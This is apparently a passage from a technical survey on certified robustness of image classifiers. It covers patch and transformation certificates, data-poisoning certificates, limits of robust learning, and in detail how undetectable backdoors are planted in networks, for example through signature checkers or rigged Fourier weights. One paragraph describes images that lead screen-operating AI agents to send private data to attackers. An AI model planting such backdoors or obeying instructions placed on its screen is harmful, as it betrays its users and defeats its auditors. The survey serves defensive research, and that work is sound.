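This certificate is deterministic and works for any classifier. With 36 masks it takes 666 runs of the network, compared with 10,000 or more for a smoothing certificate. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of images against any square patch covering 2% of the pixels, and classifies 83.9% of unaltered images correctly. Such a patch can change an image by an ℓ2 distance of 55. Certifying against a patch is easier than certifying against faint noise over the whole image, because most of the image remains trustworthy.

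*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) improved the result by training the classifier on partly covered images. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 64.9% for a version of that method and 75.5% for its own system. The *CertMask* system needs only one round of masks and hides every possible patch location under k of them. If the classifier's answers for the masked images disagree, the system outputs a label that received exactly k votes if there is one, and the majority label otherwise.

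*CertMask* proves that its masks cover every location, but not that the vote returns the correct label. Suppose there are 24 masks, k is 6, and the six masks that hide the patch vote for the correct label. Suppose also that the patch makes 17 of the other 18 vote for one wrong label, while the remaining one votes for the correct label. The correct label then has seven votes, no label has exactly six, and the wrong majority wins. Such a patch may not exist for a given image, but a proof would have to rule it out, as PatchCleanser's second round does. Without that proof, 75.5% is not a certified accuracy in the sense used here.

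Traffic signs are harder to certify than ImageNet photographs because a single mask can hide the symbol that distinguishes one sign from another. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, tested PatchCleanser on 2,000 images of German signs, with patches covering 2.4% of the pixels. It certified 4.8% of the images with an ordinary ResNet-50 and 1.7% with a smaller ordinary network, which certified none of the 651 speed-limit signs. Training the ResNet-50 on images covered by random pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra masks over the centre, raised its certified accuracy to 60.0% but lowered its accuracy on unaltered signs from 96.1% to 93.7%.

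This training pushes the network to rely on cues away from the centre of the sign. If two masks hide all the digits, a 30 and an 80 sign look the same, so a certificate for either has to depend on something else in the picture, which may not be a reliable cue on other roads. Saxena and colleagues trained each network only once. They also used digital patches, so the experiment doesn't show how well a printed sticker would work under changing light.

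A car also meets signs that may already carry a sticker, while PatchCleanser's check assumes an unaltered image. If a sticker changes the classifier's answer, the mask that covers the sticker restores the original answer, so the answers under different masks disagree and the check fails. PatchCleanser may still output the correct label, but it can't confirm that the label is certified. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) solves this by using up to four masks at once. It assumes that every input is either unaltered or carries one patch of limited size, and then determines which is the case. It reaches 35.1% on ImageNet for attacked images with 16-pixel patches, which cover about 0.5% of a 224 × 224 image. Checking every combination of four out of 36 masks, with repeats allowed, would take about 82,000 runs of the network.

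Other successors reduce the computation or change the kind of output. *PatchCURE* (2023) can apply the masks to an intermediate layer of the network instead of the image, so the earlier layers need to run only once. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the method to images with several labels, such as a street with both a cyclist and a pedestrian. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) proves only that the correct label stays among the top k, but this weaker guarantee lets it certify between 29.9% and 57.3% of samples with patches 96 pixels wide. None of these methods helps against a bag over the sign, which removes the information any classifier would need.

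### Rotation, blur and lighting

Brightening a whole image moves it a long way in the ℓ2 norm, but a single number describes the change. *Probabilistic Robustness Guarantees for Machine Learning Systems* (Weber, 2023) uses this in transformation-specific smoothing (TSS), which adds noise to the parameter of the transformation instead of adding it to every pixel as ordinary smoothing does.

For brightness, the system classifies many copies of the image, each lightened or darkened by a random amount with standard deviation σ, and takes a vote. An attacker who brightens the image by b shifts every copy by b, so the smoothing theorem applies with b in place of the ℓ2 distance. With σ = 0.2 and probabilities of 0.99 for the top label and 0.01 for the runner-up, the certificate covers any brightness change of up to 0.47, or 119 grey levels, if one ignores clipping at black and white. This corresponds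 to an ℓ2 distance of about 180 on a 224 × 224 image. The dimension barrier does not apply, because the noise for each copy is one random number instead of 150,528.

The argument works because two brightness changes in a row equal a single larger one, as do two Gaussian blurs. Rotations don't combine this way because each turn recomputes the pixels by averaging neighbours, so turning an image by 10° and then by 5° doesn't give quite the same result as turning it by 15°. For rotation and scaling, TSS therefore certifies finely spaced angles or scale factors against small ℓ2 changes. It then uses a Lipschitz constant for the image as a function of the angle or scale factor to prove that every value in between falls inside one of the certified balls. In 2021, Weber, Linyi Li and others reported a certified accuracy of 30.4% on ImageNet for rotations of up to 30° either way.

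These certificates cover little beyond the named transformation. A certificate for uniform brightness changes does not cover a shadow over half a pedestrian, and a certificate for rotating a flat image does not cover turning a camera in the street.

### Camera motion and generated changes

When a camera moves sideways, near objects shift more than distant ones, and hidden surfaces come into view. The new image depends on the shape of the scene, so nobody can compute it from the old image alone. In 2022, Hanjiang Hu and colleagues solved this problem for indoor robots with a dense three-dimensional scan of a room. They smoothed the classifier over random camera movements, rendering the view from each position, which gave a certificate in terms of how far the camera moves or turns. The certificate depends on the scan being accurate and the room staying unchanged. For a similar certificate,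 a car would need a comparable model of every street and the people in it.

No formula describes fog, snow or a dirty lens well, but a generative model can learn such changes from examples. Haoze Wu and colleagues used one in 2023 to define the set of changes to be certified. A generator G takes an image x and a short list of numbers z, called a code, and outputs an altered image. It might learn from pairs of clear and foggy pictures of the same scene. The verifier then treats the generator and the classifier h as one network and tries to prove

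h(G(x, z)) = y for every code z with ‖z‖ ≤ r

The ball of allowed perturbations is now in the generator's space of codes, where a small step can change the whole image. Wu and colleagues tested this on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and needed a new method to bound the S-shaped functions common in generators. Ladner and colleagues list one such test set, dist_shift_2023, among those verifiers attempted in the 2026 competition.

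Someone then has to certify the generator. The proof says nothing about a foggy image that G can't produce, and if G makes the fog so thick that the pedestrian disappears, it demands the wrong answer. A team can test the first problem statistically. It takes fresh pairs of clear and foggy pictures and searches for a code that reproduces each foggy one to within a small distance ε. If it succeeds on 3,000 independent pairs, then with 95% confidence G covers at least 99.9% of such pairs. The classifier must also withstand changes of size ε around every generated image. This may be good enough for weather, but an attacker can look for exactly the images that the generator misses. People would also have to check that the generated images keep their labels. (A later section discusses generators that stand in for a sensor in a control loop.)

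### Images aimed at vision-language models

Attackers can make vision-language models do more than output a wrong label. In 2025, Lukas Aichberger and colleagues attacked agents that operate a computer from screenshots. They altered parts of images, such as desktop backgrounds or pictures in social-media posts, so that an agent with the image on its screen would take harmful actions, such as sending private data to the attacker. The same altered images worked for different user requests and screen layouts.

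No certificate described so far covers this attack. One could apply smoothing or masks to the decision of whether the agent's next action is forbidden or permitted, but noise heavy enough for a useful radius would make text on the screen hard to read, and masks would hide parts that the agent needs. Each certificate would also cover only one screenshot and one request, while a task may involve dozens of steps. An attacker can also put readable instructions on the screen. Limiting changes to the pixels can't prevent this, because the agent perceives the image correctly and then follows the attacker's instructions.

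For the pedestrian camera, let S(x) be the set of altered versions of frame x that a certificate covers. The methods in this section prove that the detector gives the same answer, y, for every frame in S(x). A guarantee against a real attacker also needs a proof that anything a stated attacker could do to the scene, the lens or the image file produces a frame in S(x), and a proof that y is the right answer for every frame in S(x). The first proof would have to start from physical limits that someone can check, such as the size and number of stickers, and hold for the attacker's best choice rather than for a random sample. The second needs a formal definition of when a frame still shows a pedestrian. For agents that act on what they see, both proofs would have to cover all requests and whole sequences of actions.

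## Guarantees against tampered training data and hidden backdoors

The attackers in the previous sections alter the inputs to a finished network. An attacker who can tamper with the training images, or who trains the network for a customer, can build in a failure beforehand. An honest developer who trains on images from strangers can limit the influence of any small number of those images, but a buyer who receives a finished network from a dishonest trainer has only the network itself to work with.

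### What a poisoning certificate says

Poisoning attacks have three different aims, which *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) distinguishes:

- An untargeted attack lowers accuracy in general. A held-out test on clean images reveals the damage.
- A targeted attack makes the network misclassify particular inputs, such as the view at one junction. A held-out test will almost certainly miss this.
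- A backdoor attack teaches the network a trigger. A pedestrian detector might work normally until a small yellow square appears in the frame, and then report that the road is empty. Ordinary test frames don't contain the square.

A certificate against all three has to cover individual predictions. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, define it as follows. Let g(T, x) be the label that a system trained on the set T gives to input x. The certificate is a number ρ such that

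g(U, x) = g(T, x) for every training set U with |T ⊖ U| ≤ ρ

Here T ⊖ U contains the examples that belong to exactly one of the two sets. Each insertion or deletion counts as one change. Altering an image or its label counts as two, because it is a deletion followed by an insertion. The attacker may know everything about the system and insert any images.

### Voting among networks that share no data

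Levine and Feizi obtain this certificate by splitting up the training set:

1. A fixed rule assigns each labelled image to one of k parts. The rule looks only at that image, for example at the sum of its pixel values, so changing one image can't move the others.
2. The developer trains one network on each part. The random seed and the order of the images are fixed, so each network depends only on the contents of its own part.
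3. The networks vote on each new input. If there is a tie, the label that comes first in a fixed list wins.

One insertion or deletion changes one part, and so at most one vote. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winner to the runner-up and reduces the margin by two. The certified number of changes is therefore half the margin, rounded down. If the runner-up would win a tie, the developer subtracts one from the margin before halving it.

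Suppose there are 50 parts, and 28 networks vote "cat", 12 vote "dog" and the other ten votes are scattered. The margin is 16, and each change can reduce it by two, so eight changes could produce a 20 to 20 tie. If "cat" comes before "dog" in the list, "cat" wins the tie, but a ninth change could make the vote 19 to 21, so the certificate is 8. If "dog" comes first, the certificate is 7.

In practice, the developer has only the set that may already be poisoned. The certificate still holds, because the distance between two sets is the same in both directions. If the certificate computed from the poisoned set is 8 and the attacker made at most 8 changes, a model trained on the clean set would have given the same answer.

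With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images split into 50 parts of about 1,000 each, the vote classified 70.2% of unaltered test images correctly. For half of all test images, the answer was correct and certified against nine insertions or deletions of training images, or four altered ones. More parts allow a larger voting margin but leave each network with less data. With 250 parts, accuracy fell to 55.7% and the median certificate fell to five insertions or deletions. With 1,000 parts, the system classified fewer than half the test images correctly even without an attack.

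The result is much better if the attacker can change only labels. Each network can then learn visual features from all the images and use only the labels from its own part. With 1,000 parts, this version certified half of the CIFAR-10 test images against 392 changed labels, and its accuracy was 89.0%.

Later methods refine the voting. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) trains several networks on each image, assigned by a fixed pattern. A poisoned image then reaches more networks, but the attacker can't choose them individually to target only the votes that matter.

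*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) conjectures that if every learner needs at least n clean examples to classify an input correctly, a training set of N examples can tolerate only on the order of N/n poisoned ones. If this is right, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already optimal up to a constant factor. Large gains would have to come from networks that learn from fewer examples, as in the label-only version, where each network needed about 50 labels.

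These certificates cover very few changes relative to the size of web-scraped training sets, which can contain billions of images. With 50 parts, no certificate can exceed 25 changes, however large the training set is, but the owner of one popular website might supply thousands of images. Tolerating the same proportion of changes as on CIFAR-10 would mean tolerating 180,000 changes in a billion images. That would require at least 360,000 parts, with fewer than 3,000 images each, and running at least 360,000 networks for every prediction.

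Partition voting also covers backdoors, provided the trigger does not work without poisoned training data (*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks*, 2023). A certificate for a frame with the yellow square proves that poisoning did not change the answer. If the square alone fools a cleanly trained system, the certified answer is wrong.

### Other threat models and ordinary training

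An attacker may be able to change many training images, but each only slightly. In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) limit how many training examples the attacker can change, how far each image can move, how far each label can move, and how far the test image can move. The attacker cannot insert or delete training examples.

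Rose and Oprea's defence extends randomised smoothing to the whole training process. It trains many models, each on a random selection of the data with noise added to images and labels, then adds noise to the test image and takes a vote among the models. The certificate depends on how far the attacker can shift the distribution of this noisy data. Rose and Oprea bound the shift with f-divergences, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Bounds for the separate kinds of noise combine by simple rules, so a new mixture of attacks doesn't need a proof from scratch.

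Another approach keeps ordinary training and bounds the effect that tampered data could have on it. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) does this for gradient-based training by bounding the weights that it could produce, much as interval bounds limit a network's scores. One experiment fine-tuned a classifier to tell normal from abnormal retinal scans, using 6,000 images per training step. If an attacker could change about 500 of these by slightly more than 0.02 per pixel value, the certified accuracy fell below the accuracy the network had before fine-tuning. Even with no tampered training data, allowing test-time changes of 0.009 reduced certified accuracy below 50%.

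The mixed-integer programming method is described as the first general method that is both sound and complete for standard training. Exact answers are likely to require a lot of computation. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) proved that finding the exact robustness of a prediction to changed labels is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so they compute lower and upper bounds instead.

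### Backdoors that no efficient auditor can find

Poisoning certificates assume that whoever runs the training is honest. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a malicious trainer who returns a classifier and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can turn any input x into a nearby x′ that gets a different label. The backdoor is undetectable if no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the tampered classifier from an honestly trained one. This is called black-box undetectability if the algorithm can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and white-box undetectability if it also sees all the weights.

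The black-box construction uses digital signatures. Only the holder of a secret key can feasibly sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The trainer adds a signature checker to the network, which treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its possible signature. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the network's answer. For the pedestrian camera, the trainer could put a 512-bit signature into the lowest bits of 512 colour values. This changes each value by no more than 1/255 and moves the image by at most 0.09 in the ℓ2 norm.

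The signature-based backdoor works for any classifier, and its security requires only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Even someone with the weights can't find an input on which the tampered and original models differ, though they may well notice the signature checker. The backdoor can also survive further training. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show how to rewrite any network, making it modestly larger, so that gradient descent leaves its weights unchanged. In the simple version, the attacker needs exact control of the image file, because sensor noise would destroy the signature. Error-correcting codes can make the backdoor less sensitive to noise.

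The white-box construction applies to random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with one hidden layer of cosines:

h(x) = sign of Σ wᵢ · cos( 2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ) )

An honest trainer draws the weights gᵢ from a Gaussian distribution and trains only the wᵢ. A malicious trainer chooses a secret vector s and draws the gᵢ so that each product gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign and therefore the answer.

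The gᵢ look like ordinary Gaussian numbers to an auditor who doesn't know s. Telling them apart would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem at least as hard as lattice problems that underlie modern cryptography. The trainer follows the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers, so a proof that the training ran correctly would also have to cover where those numbers came from. One weakness of the backdoor is that its key is x′ − x, so anyone who sees an input before and after the change can reuse it.

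A similar construction works for neural networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. It relies on the difficulty of finding a planted clique, a group of points hidden in a random graph that are all connected to each other.

### Which certificates this blocks

Suppose a training method always returns robust classifiers, but someone can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in them. Every input to the tampered classifier has an adversarial example, so a sound certifier must reject that classifier. If the certifier were also efficient and approved honest classifiers more than negligibly often, it could be used to detect the backdoor, which contradicts the assumption. An efficient and sound certifier can therefore approve honest classifiers only negligibly often.

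The signature construction exists for every training method, so it rules out certifying a received classifier from its outputs alone. Randomised smoothing is consistent with this because it certifies the voted version of the classifier, not the classifier itself. For certifiers that inspect the weights, the argument depends on a white-box backdoor for the particular training method. Conversely, where an efficient certificate exists, no undetectable backdoor can work within the certified radius. A Lipschitz network's certificate is valid whoever trained the network, because the network's scores change too slowly for a 512-bit signature to cause a large jump.

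Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that an efficient attacker without the key to the lattice-based construction can find even stronger adversarial examples than the backdoor provides. Honest networks of this type presumably have such examples too, since otherwise searching for them would reveal the tampering. If so, the backdoor does not remove any certificate that an honest network could have had.

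### Extending the constructions to deep networks

Extending undetectable white-box backdoors from one random layer to a deployed network is difficult. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains that the original proofs compare the weights with a known random distribution, which doesn't exist for a pre-trained network, and that they avoid the interactions between layers. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) found that even the single-layer construction has parts that are harder to implement than the theory suggests.

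In 2024, Kalavasis and colleagues used indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs, to plant white-box backdoors in a class of deep networks and language models. Such obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use, and in their setting even models without a backdoor contain obfuscated circuits.

Bogdanov and colleagues describe an invariance-based attack on deep networks whose first layer is a fixed random Gaussian matrix that compresses n input values to m. The later layers must neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and the inputs must be bounded integers. The trainer plants a vector z that the first layer maps almost to zero, so x and x + z give nearly the same output for every x. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, nobody without z can efficiently find two inputs whose outputs are comparably close.

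Even an auditor with unlimited computing power has an advantage of only about √(m/n) in telling this network from an honestly trained one, where the first layer compresses n inputs to m numbers. This advantage is small only if m is much smaller than n. Ignoring constants and logarithms, limiting it to 1% would mean compressing the camera's 921,600 colour values to about 92 numbers, which may be too few to recognise pedestrians.

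| Construction | Networks covered | Auditor sees | Undetectability relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Any classifier | Outputs only | One-way functions |
| Random Fourier features | One hidden cosine layer | All weights | Lattice problems |
| Random ReLU | One hidden ReLU layer | All weights | Planted clique |
| Obfuscation | Deep networks that contain obfuscated circuits | All weights | Secure obfuscation |
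| Planted vector | Deep networks with a compressing random first layer | All weights | No computational assumption |

An attacker who can only poison labels can't match these constructions. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) considers the rule V that decides whether an input contains the trigger. If training on examples labelled according to V installs the backdoor, that training is an efficient way to learn V. Poisoning therefore can't install a backdoor whose rule is too hard to learn, and a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can reconstruct V by running the same training.

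Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. When the secret rule was easy, the attack and the reconstruction began to succeed together. When it was cryptographically hard, both stayed at chance. The theorem assumes that the defender already has examples with the trigger, and getting them may be the hardest part in practice. It also assumes that V reaches the model only through labels, whereas the constructions in the table use the random numbers or the weights.

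### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) presents a defence against backdoors that works without knowing whether the model has one. The defence replaces the model's answers with answers that would be essentially the same if the model had been clean. It requires nothing of the model except good average accuracy, which can be checked with a held-out test. Its main assumption is about the true labels.

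Suppose the correct output is close to a linear function of the input, and the attacker has corrupted the model at an input x\* and everywhere near it. Randomised smoothing would fail, because all its noisy copies would land in the corrupted region. The new method works as follows:

1. Draw two random points on a line with x\*, in such a way that each point on its own is uniformly distributed over the whole input region.
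2. Ask the model for its output at both points and extend the straight line through the two outputs to x\*.
3. Repeat this several times and take the median.

The model is accurate at most points, and the attacker can't predict which ones the defender will draw, so most of the estimates are sound. The number of queries doesn't grow with the number of input values, and the method needs no labelled data.

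However, extending the line magnifies small errors. The theorem guarantees an error of at most δ at x\* only if the model's error is within δ/(20n) on most points, where n is the number of input values. For the pedestrian camera, 20n is about 18 million.

A second method produces an entire clean model for functions on yes/no inputs that are sums of a few parity rules, each with a substantial weight. A parity rule depends only on whether an even or odd number of selected inputs are "yes". Small decision trees are an example of such functions. An accurate model must contain all the important rules, whatever the attacker hid in it, so the defender extracts these rules and re-estimates their weights from clean samples.

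Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues also handle outputs close to polynomials, but the linear and polynomial theorems assume that inputs are spread uniformly over a convex region or follow a similarly well-understood distribution. Photographs don't meet this condition, and nobody has shown that the function indicating whether a photograph contains a pedestrian is close to any of these functions.

### Defendability and learnability

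Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask when a defender can detect a trigger as it arrives. They define this through a game over a family F of classifiers with two labels:

1. The attacker chooses a data distribution D and an original classifier f in F.
2. Chance draws a trigger x\* from D.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored classifier f\* in F that differs from f at x\* but on at most a share ε of inputs overall.
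4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f\* with the trigger, and must decide which.

The family is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some defender wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The trigger x\* must be random because, if the attacker could choose it freely, the original and backdoored classifiers could be interchangeable, and no defender could tell them apart.

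A defender with unlimited computing power can win with confidence close to 1 exactly when ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension of F. In the proof, the defender relearns the classifier many times from random inputs labelled by the suspicious model, then compares the copies' majority answer with the model's answer on the input in question. Each copy is trained on only about 1/(5ε) inputs, so its training data probably contain none of the altered ones.

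Rare backdoors are therefore easier to detect in this game, although they are harder to find with a held-out test. For a family as large as ResNet-18, d is at least about ten million, so the guarantee covers only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in ten million.

When computing power is limited, a family that is efficiently PAC learnable is also efficiently defendable. Defence can be faster than learning. For example, in a small decision tree with uniformly distributed inputs, a trigger that affects few inputs tends to lie at the end of an unusually long branch, so the defender only has to check the branch's length.

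But if one-way functions and efficient obfuscation exist, no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing for the family of all polynomial-size circuits. Neural networks can represent such circuits, so no efficient defence would work for every network. Because the proof uses deliberately scrambled programs, it remains open whether networks produced by ordinary training can be defended. Christiano and colleagues also ask whether the result still holds for circuits of logarithmic depth.

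There is still no theorem on tampered data for a method that trains one network on a billion web-scraped images. Such a theorem would have to guarantee that, for at least 90% of new frames, the network's answer is correct and would stay the same after any 100,000 insertions or deletions in the training data.

For a network from an untrusted trainer, the theorem would need an efficient procedure that uses far fewer clean frames than training from scratch. The procedure's answers would have to be nearly as accurate as the network's, and provably almost independent of anything the trainer hid, even on inputs the trainer chooses. The proof would have to replace the assumption that real camera labels are nearly linear with a property of those labels that can be tested. Its error also couldn't grow with the number of colour values.

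## Theorems on the limits of robust learning

Even with clean training data and an honest trainer, nobody has produced a network that is nearly as accurate under attack as on ordinary photographs. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, list four possible reasons:

- No robust classifier exists.
- One exists, but finding it takes too much training data.
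- The data are sufficient, but finding it takes too much computation.
- Nobody has hit on the right algorithm yet.

For each of the first three obstacles, researchers have constructed a task in which it is provably present, or nearly so. New inputs in these tasks come from the same distribution as the training data, so the obstacles are separate from the impossibility results on distribution shift. Whether they matter for a camera depends on how closely photographs resemble the inputs in these tasks.

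### The number of examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, study a task with two bell-shaped clouds of inputs. An input with label y = ±1 is

x = y · θ + σ · noise

where θ is an unknown list of d numbers, each typically of size 1, and the noise is Gaussian.

Suppose d is 921,600, as for the pedestrian camera, and σ is 20. Each value alone carries almost no information about the label, but there are so many values that one labelled example is enough. The learner uses that example as a template, multiplies it value by value with each new input, and takes the sign of the sum, which gives the right label about 99% of the time. But the template is mostly noise, and an attacker who can change every value by up to 0.25 can cause an error almost every time by pushing each value against the template's sign. Averaging several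 examples reduces the noise in the template. By my calculation from the same formulas, it takes about 27 examples to restore 99% accuracy under attack.

Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning method can avoid this growth. For σ of order d^¼, if

n ≤ c · ε² · √d / ln d

for a certain constant c, every method has an expected error of almost 50% under attack, which is no better than always giving the same answer. The proof goes as follows:

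1. Treat θ as a random draw. After n examples, the learner expects new positive inputs to cluster around some list of numbers z, and new negative ones around −z.
2. The attacker subtracts z from positive inputs and adds it to negative ones. Both clouds now have the same centre, and nothing distinguishes them.
3. The attacker may do this as long as no entry of z exceeds ε. With few examples z is small, because the data reveal little about θ.

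The theorem describes how the required number of training examples grows, but that number can be small. In the camera-sized case, the exact formula rules out learning from one example but not from two.

Photographs don't form two Gaussian clouds, and a second model in the same paper shows how much the distribution of the data matters. In this model, every input value is +1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each value back to ±1 undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. MNIST digits are nearly black and white, and adding a similar thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of digits needed for robust training. The layer made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10.

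There is better evidence that CIFAR-10 has too little data. An adversarially trained network classified every training image correctly under attack, but only 47% of test images. Without an attack, it classified 87% of test images correctly. The network evidently had the capacity to classify all 50,000 training images robustly, but this robustness didn't generalise to new images.

The extra data need not be enormous. Bubeck and his co-authors proved that if a finite family F contains a robust classifier for every version of the task, on the order of ln|F| examples are enough to find one. The proof applies the union bound from ordinary learning to worst-case errors. For a task like Schmidt's, the number of examples is proportional to d.

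### Robust classifiers outside the family

In ordinary learning, any method that returns a member with the fewest training errors can learn a family with a finite VC dimension, for every distribution. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (*VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, 2019) found that this guarantee fails for worst-case errors, even if the VC dimension is 1.

Their construction uses inputs that are far apart and all have the label "pedestrian". Each classifier in the family outputs "pedestrian" everywhere except at a few points, which lie inside the norm balls of some of these inputs. It classifies every unaltered input correctly but is vulnerable on those whose norm balls contain one of its points. No two classifiers share a point, which keeps the VC dimension at 1. The learner can discard classifiers that are vulnerable near its training examples, but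 it can't determine which of the others are vulnerable elsewhere. For any number of examples, there is a distribution on which the classifier it chooses has a worst-case error above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7, although the family contains a perfectly robust classifier.

Always answering "pedestrian" would solve the task, but that rule isn't in the family. An improper learner may return rules from outside the family, and Montasser and colleagues proved that some improper learner always succeeds if the family's VC dimension is finite. Their learner takes many small subsets of the training data and, for each one, finds a classifier in the family that is robust on the whole subset. A boosting procedure then selects a list of these classifiers such that, for every permitted change to every training example, a majority is right. The majority vote depends on only a few training examples,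 so its robustness extends to new inputs by a compression argument.

This positive theorem needs no assumption about photographs, but its bound is far too large to be useful for deep networks. The number of examples it requires grows with the product of the VC dimension and the dual VC dimension. The dual swaps the roles of inputs and classifiers, and can be exponentially larger than the VC dimension. If both were only ten million, the bound would be of order 10¹⁴ examples. The learner must also check every permitted change to every image. The negative theorem relies on a very artificial family of classifiers, and nobody has shown that neural networks behave like it. However, it removes one reason to insist on a single network. Randomised smoothing, for instance, classifies by a vote, and the resulting classifier usually lies outside the family of its base classifier.

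### When finding a robust classifier is intractable

Bubeck and his co-authors also constructed a task in which the data are sufficient and computation is the obstacle. Their result concerns statistical query algorithms, which never look at individual examples. They ask for the average of some function of input and label, and receive it with a small error. Most known learning methods fit this description, including stochastic gradient descent. The task has three properties:

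- An efficient algorithm learns to classify unaltered inputs with a simple linear rule.
- With unlimited computing time, a polynomial number of examples is enough to learn a classifier that withstands large changes.
- A statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to learn one that withstands even small changes.

The construction starts from a Gaussian distribution and places the two classes far apart along a few random directions, so a robust classifier is possible. But the classes' low-order moments match those of the Gaussian, so almost any query gets the same answer as it would on the original Gaussian. The algorithm would have to guess the hidden directions from exponentially many candidates in high dimensions.

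The theorem does not cover nearest-neighbour methods, among others. *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) covers all efficient algorithms by relying on a standard cryptographic assumption. In its task, a classifier exists that tolerates changes about as large as the inputs. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) describes the earlier result as a gap between efficient and inefficient learners, since robust and ordinary learning need comparable numbers of examples when there is no time limit.

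Computational hardness can also help the defender. *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) takes a problem with a vulnerable classifier and constructs a related problem in which adversarial examples still exist, but an attacker with limited computing power rarely finds them.

These theorems concern finding a robust classifier, whereas the NP-completeness of verification concerns checking an existing one. Nobody has shown that classifying photographs robustly is hard in the way the theorems describe. At small radii it evidently isn't, because efficient learners make almost no progress on the theorems' hard tasks, while certified training reaches 66% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. A milder computational barrier could still explain why certified training doesn't reach 90%.

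### Concentration on a high-dimensional sphere

The geometric theorems apply to every classifier, however much data and computing time went into it, so they are more restrictive than the dimension barrier for smoothing, which limits only one kind of certificate.

Suppose camera frames were spread evenly over a sphere in d = 921,600 dimensions, with a typical deviation of 0.25 per colour value from the average frame. The sphere's radius is then 0.25 · √d = 240. Along any direction through the centre, a random point's position is close to Gaussian with a standard deviation of only 0.25, so nearly all points lie in a thin band around the equator perpendicular to that direction.

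If a classifier errs on 1% of the sphere and its errors form a cap at one end of the chosen direction, the cap begins 2.33 standard deviations, or 0.58, from the equator. Half of all frames therefore lie within about 0.58 of an error, and 99% lie within 1.16. By a classic isoperimetric theorem, a cap is the best case, since any other error region of the same size has at least as many points near it. A distance of 0.58 spread over the whole frame changes each colour value by about 0.15 grey levels. Lowering the error rate to one in a billion increases the distance only to 1.5.

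Several groups published theorems of this kind in 2018. Shafahi and colleagues extended the argument to other distributions, provided they are not too concentrated in one place, and Mahloujifar and colleagues extended it to other spaces with the same geometry. Fawzi and colleagues assumed that a smooth generator produces images from Gaussian random numbers. Gilmer and colleagues trained networks to separate two concentric spheres and found adversarial examples near most points. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn point out that a classifier that measures each point's distance from the centre would be robust on that task.

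Schmidt and colleagues object that Fawzi's limits would apply to human vision too, although people easily recognise most images that fool networks. Bubeck and colleagues add that the generator for real images may have to be so sensitive to its random numbers that the theorem permits large robust radii. The human counterexample isn't conclusive, because attackers design their images using the network's gradients, and nobody can compute those for a brain. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, cite experiments in which small changes designed against robust networks also fooled people.

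Certificates are stronger evidence. The best smoothed classifier for ImageNet misclassifies 17.2% of unaltered pictures and has a certified accuracy of 71.1% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5. On the sphere, a classifier with that error rate could be certified for at most 15% of inputs at this radius. The limit would still be only 48% if each value had a standard deviation of 0.5, the largest possible for values between 0 and 1. So if changes this small never alter the correct label, photographs can't be spread out like points on the sphere.

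A likely reason is that photographs vary in far fewer directions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, estimate that the set of images in one class has about 20 dimensions. On a 20-dimensional sphere sized for CIFAR-10, the distance of 0.58 becomes about 7. However, an attacker who edits pixels can produce images outside the set of natural images, and the sphere argument doesn't apply to those.

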